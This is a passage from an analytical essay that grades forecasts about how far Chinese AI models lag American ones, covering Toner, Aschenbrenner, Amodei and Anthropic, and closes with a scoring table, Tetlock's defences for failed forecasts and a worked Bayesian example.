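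Toner, Xiao and Ding mostly cited disappointing Chinese models as evidence. WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot with recorded demonstrations instead of live ones, and early users found that it made mistakes in basic mathematics. The three compared Chinese developers to a cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did.

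If that gap had lasted until January 2025, the best Chinese models would have been about as good as American ones from 2022. The estimate was too long even for 2023, because China needed only 14 months to pass GPT-4. But the three specialists also wrote that China did not seem poised to surge ahead, and on Epoch's index it hasn't. They said Chinese AI might "turn a corner", but not when or what that would look like.

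They were partly right about the causes. Of the Chinese models they examined, 17 used Nvidia's chips and only three used Chinese ones, and most leading Chinese developers still depended on Nvidia in 2026. They also expected censorship and strict rules to hold companies back, because keeping a chatbot away from forbidden subjects would make it less useful. Such rules may have delayed some products but did not stop DeepSeek from building a model close to o1. The slipstream comparison fits companies that trained on American models' outputs, but it fits R1 less well because DeepSeek had published its main training method before o1 came out.

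Jeffrey Ding, one of the three, also proposed judging China by diffusion, meaning how well a country spreads a technology through its economy, separately from its capacity to innovate. In his US Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), he argued that by this measure China was far from being a scientific and technological superpower. R1 provides almost no evidence about this, because a country can build an excellent model that few of its factories and hospitals use. Ding was wrong about the size of the model gap in the other publication, but his claim about diffusion remains open.

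Not everyone judged China this way. Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison emphasised its growing strength in AI research in their report "Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?" An article in China Leadership Monitor makes the same argument as Ding and criticises the report for exaggerating China's challenge. In 2025 Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* rejected the idea that either country could achieve true dominance. In December 2025 Dan Wang wrote, in a letter quoted by the Lowy Institute, that China was behind "but not by years", with its models sometimes a bit closer and sometimes a bit further away. That has been accurate so far, but it was a much easier judgement to make eleven months after R1.

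Reactions in 2026 sometimes understated the lead. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead, which some experts had put at three years or more in late 2022, had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, whose new model was part of the story. Epoch later put K3 about five months behind. In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was alongside GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, at about a fifth of the running cost. GPT-5.5 was then two months old, but CAISI judged GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

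### Compute-policy analysts

In Pilz, Heim and Brown's 2023 model, followers reproduce old capabilities ever more cheaply while leaders develop new ones. This fits both R1 and the lag that followed. But they predicted only the pattern, not the length of the lag, so a lag of two months or twenty would have fitted almost as well.

After R1, analysts of chip policy disagreed about how export controls would affect China's progress. The Foundation for American Innovation expected the controls to hold China back more each year, which looked right for 15 months, until K3 shortened China's lag. Brookings suggested that chip scarcity might be speeding up China's progress, but DeepSeek's lag grew while its chips were scarce. The evidence so far better supports Lin and Heim of RAND, who argued that scarcity mainly limits experiments.

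### Safety and laboratory strategists

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one essay, *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicted that a few American laboratories would be far ahead of other countries and of open models within a couple of years, because they had stopped publishing their methods. This prediction depended on the methods not leaking, but he expected American laboratories to leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

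He estimated that secret methods could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute, and that the chip controls made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies. Assume that both sides had equal budgets and that effective compute grew 7.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example. If the secrets were safe, the total advantage would be 30-fold to 300-fold, for a lag of

ln 30 / ln 7.5 ≈ 1.7 years to ln 300 / ln 7.5 ≈ 2.8 years

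If all the secrets leaked, only the threefold cost of chips would remain:

ln 3 / ln 7.5 ≈ 0.55 years, or about six and a half months

From 2023 to 2025, the lag on Epoch's index averaged seven months, close to what Aschenbrenner's figures imply if China had learned everything. The match doesn't show that anything leaked, because China would have had the same lag if its researchers had discovered equally good methods themselves.

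R1 is stronger evidence against Aschenbrenner's explanation. He named reinforcement learning as part of the next great breakthrough, whose secrets he said needed protecting. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later, and DeepSeek matched much of its performance four months after that, apparently with its own method. American agencies have since accused Chinese companies of copying models' outputs on a large scale, but buying answers through false accounts is different from stealing the research behind them. A successful theft might also stay secret for years, so his prediction about leaks has been neither proven nor refuted.

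In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, he wrote that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs. He warned readers not to dismiss China, because it could build power stations faster and its chip factories were already good enough for large-scale AI. A year later, DeepSeek reportedly could not complete a training run on Huawei chips, so he was too optimistic about Chinese chips. He also thought a lead of a few months might be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion, but nothing had tested that by December 2026.

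Reviewers disagree about how to grade his record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded three predictions as on track and only one as wrong, the prediction that open models would fade while secret methods gave the United States a durable advantage. The reviewer put V4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max three to six months behind. Epoch estimated nine months for V4's preview and six for Qwen, but even a nine-month gap is far from the predicted fading.

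The reviewer rejected the narrower reading that Aschenbrenner meant only the very best models would stay private, arguing that his policies depended on the broader claim. That is reasonable, but the scorecard leaves out his condition about leaks. One reader replied that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed in the closed companies' advantage. The reviewer conceded that the margin for the grade was not huge, and promised to change the grade if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

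Jamie Harris's March 2026 review, *How did Leopold do*, prompted an argument about whether the predicted arms race had begun. One commenter saw no sign of it and thought China only had companies that distilled other people's models. Another found Chinese companies much more competitive than in 2024, even allowing for distillation, but saw little evidence of a national push for powerful AI. The second pointed out that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's chips to help Huawei, which is hard to reconcile with a government that thinks it is in a desperate race.

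Amodei also argued for an American lead, but he considered chip controls the most important factor in preserving it, while Aschenbrenner thought protecting secrets mattered much more. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted by Mateusz, proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek military superiority through AI and share the benefits with countries that supported it. The proposal assumed that a lead was possible, but no measurable prediction about early 2025 followed from it.

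In the week after R1's release, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China could get them too, the world would be bipolar, with two AI powers, and China might pull ahead by concentrating on military uses. If it couldn't, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He wrote that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

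By December 2026 such AI had not arrived, so the forecast cannot be judged until the end of 2027. The evidence so far is mixed. China has had trouble getting advanced chips, as Amodei would expect in a unipolar world, but its best public models are only months behind. His claim about controls has already failed in one respect. In 2026 the United States approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to China, and Beijing kept many of them out. Amodei had opposed the sales, and in January he compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

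A smaller forecast in the same essay is easier to check. Amodei thought that several companies could make good reasoning models only because the method was new and cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending grew. If "good" means close to the frontier, he was right for over a year, as the lag behind it grew after R1. But DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all released better reasoning models over the next 18 months, so he was wrong if "good" means useful and competitive.

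In May 2026 his company extended the argument in *2028* (Anthropic, 2026), which put American models at least several months ahead, in agreement with the measurements. *2028* attributed the closeness of Chinese models to their developers' talent and to the use of foreign data centres, smuggled chips and distillation. It argued that the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the government closed the loopholes that allow the last three. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. At the growth rates used above, that ratio produces a lag of about 14 months. The lower end of the forecast is therefore plausible if Anthropic is right about the loopholes, but a 24-month lag would require a ratio of 7.5², or about 56, unless American companies also had better methods.

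Other people concerned with AI safety doubted the whole approach. A LessWrong forum post, also titled *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, singled out the claim about a unipolar world as the part that seemed wrong. Mateusz also describes *The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman. They argue that racing is self-defeating if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, because a rival that believes this has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. Their argument is about the effects of a large lead, so a small gap between public models cannot confirm or refute it.

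### The scores

In the table, a forecast is right about persistence if it implied that American models would still be ahead in 2026. "Untested" means that there has not yet been a fair test of the forecast.

| Forecast | Size of the lag | Persistence | Cause | Strategic meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google memo, May 2023 | Too small | Wrong so far | Mostly wrong | Wrong so far |
| Altman, June 2023 | No figure | Wrong if he meant all newcomers | Partly right | No claim |
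| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | Too long | Right | Partly right | Untested |
| Ding, September 2023 | No claim | No claim | No claim | Untested |
| Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023 | No figure | Right | Plausible | Untested |
| Schmidt, May 2024 | Too long | Right | Plausible | Untested |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Too long, unless secrets leaked | Right | Unproven | Untested |
| State of AI, October 2024 | Right | No claim | No claim | No claim |
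| Schmidt, November 2024 | Wrong direction | Wrong | Wrong about Chinese chips | Untested |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Slightly too long for V3 | Open until the end of 2027 | Partly right | Untested |
| Wang, December 2025 | Right | Right | No claim | Untested |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Right | Open until 2028 | Unproven | Untested |

Before R1, forecasters from three communities expected a lag of years, so the error was not limited to one group. Most of their claims about strategy have not been tested, because they concern AI much more powerful than anything released by 2026, or wars and economic changes that haven't happened.

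### Why the forecasts are hard to score

Some forecasts are so vague that almost any result would fit them. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a summary by CSET, Toner's research institute at Georgetown University, says only that Chinese AI "lags behind" American AI and relies heavily on American research. That was still true in December 2026. The full article put the gap at two or three years, which was wrong. Someone who remembered only the summary would think the forecast was better than it was.

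Hindsight makes predictions harder to judge. After R1, Amodei wrote that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. He may well have expected something like it, but a claim published after the event is weak evidence of foresight. People also tend to look up forecasts that make a good story. Altman's "hopeless" remark became famous again because DeepSeek seemed to refute it, while few people revisit the many dull predictions that were roughly right.

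Many of these forecasts were also arguments for a policy. Toner and her co-authors wanted regulation, Amodei wanted chip controls, and Aschenbrenner wanted better security. A useful warning can turn out wrong because people act on it. If laboratories had protected their secrets because of Aschenbrenner's essays, the leaks he predicted might never have happened.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock listed seven defences that experts use when their forecasts seem to have failed. Both sides of the debate over AI leads have used some of them.

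- **The conditions were not met.** Anthropic explained the short American lead by pointing to loopholes in the controls. The Google memo's author predicted that open models would win "unless" OpenAI changed its stance, and OpenAI has since released open models of its own.
- **Something unexpected intervened.** In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's best models, and the company shut off access to them for everyone, according to Axios. A believer in fast following could blame such restrictions for any later growth in the lag, since they leave less to copy.
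- **It almost happened.** When no Chinese model had taken first place, State of AI wrote that the remaining distance was about one release cycle.
- **It will happen later.** "Eventually", in the Google memo, sets no date by which its author could be wrong.
- **Nobody could have predicted it.** In the week after K3's announcement, Ryan Fedasiuk, who had declared that China had caught up, told Chow that nobody truly knew what was going on. That may have been a fair description of Washington at the time, but the same words would excuse any forecast.
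- **It was the right mistake to make.** Aschenbrenner urged Americans to assume that China would make an all-out effort. If it never does, he could say that preparing for one was still prudent.
- **An unlikely event happened.** Someone who expected a two-year lag could call R1 a lucky exception, because it arrived just when reasoning models were new and easy to match.

Some of the forecasters' defences are accurate. R1 did benefit from good timing, the lag did grow afterwards, and Amodei's forecast was conditional on China's access to chips. A conditional defence is much more convincing if the forecaster stated the condition beforehand and outsiders can check whether it was met. Outsiders will soon be able to check Anthropic's forecast this way, because the government restricted remote access to foreign data centres in November 2026. If officials enforce that rule, stop smuggling and curb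 distillation, and the lag still doesn't grow by 2028, loopholes will no longer explain the result.

### A worked example of weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule combines evidence that points in different directions. It starts with the odds someone gave a claim before seeing the evidence, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new fact. This ratio is how probable the fact is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival claim is true. The figures below are illustrative.

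Take versions of the two accounts that can't both be right, and suppose that the fast-follower account gave a 60 percent chance of something like R1 appearing within months of o1, while the lead-based account gave it 10 percent. R1 then favours fast following by 6 to 1. Next, suppose that once R1 existed, the fast-follower account gave a 40 percent chance that China would still be months behind in late 2026, and the lead-based account gave 80 percent. The persisting lag favours the lead-based account by 2 to 1. For someone who began with even odds, the result is

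1 × (60 / 10) × (40 / 80) = 1 × 6 × ½ = 3

or 3 to 1 in favour of fast following, which is a 75 percent chance. Other people would reach different conclusions from the same evidence:

| Odds for fast following before R1 | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 4 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

Everyone has moved towards the fast-following account, but the person in the top row still thinks the lead-based account is more likely. Both camps could therefore reason correctly from the same record and still disagree.

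Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, with similar mathematics scores. Whatever made R1 possible, such as published research or the example of o1, probably made Kimi possible too, so giving Kimi another ratio of 6 to 1 could count the same evidence twice. It would raise the final odds to 18 to 1. If R1 already made Kimi likely under both accounts, a ratio of 1.5 to 1 might be more reasonable, and the final odds would be 4.5 to 1.

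The result depends even more on which version of the lead-based account is tested. The 10 percent chance fits someone who expected China to stay years behind, but a close follower would have been much less surprising under Pilz, Heim and Brown's model. If R1 had a 50 percent chance under a version based on that model, R1 would favour fast following by only 60 / 50, or 1.2 to 1. With the same ratio for the persisting lag, the final odds of fast following would be 0.6 to 1, or a 37.5 percent chance, so the lead-based account would be more likely.
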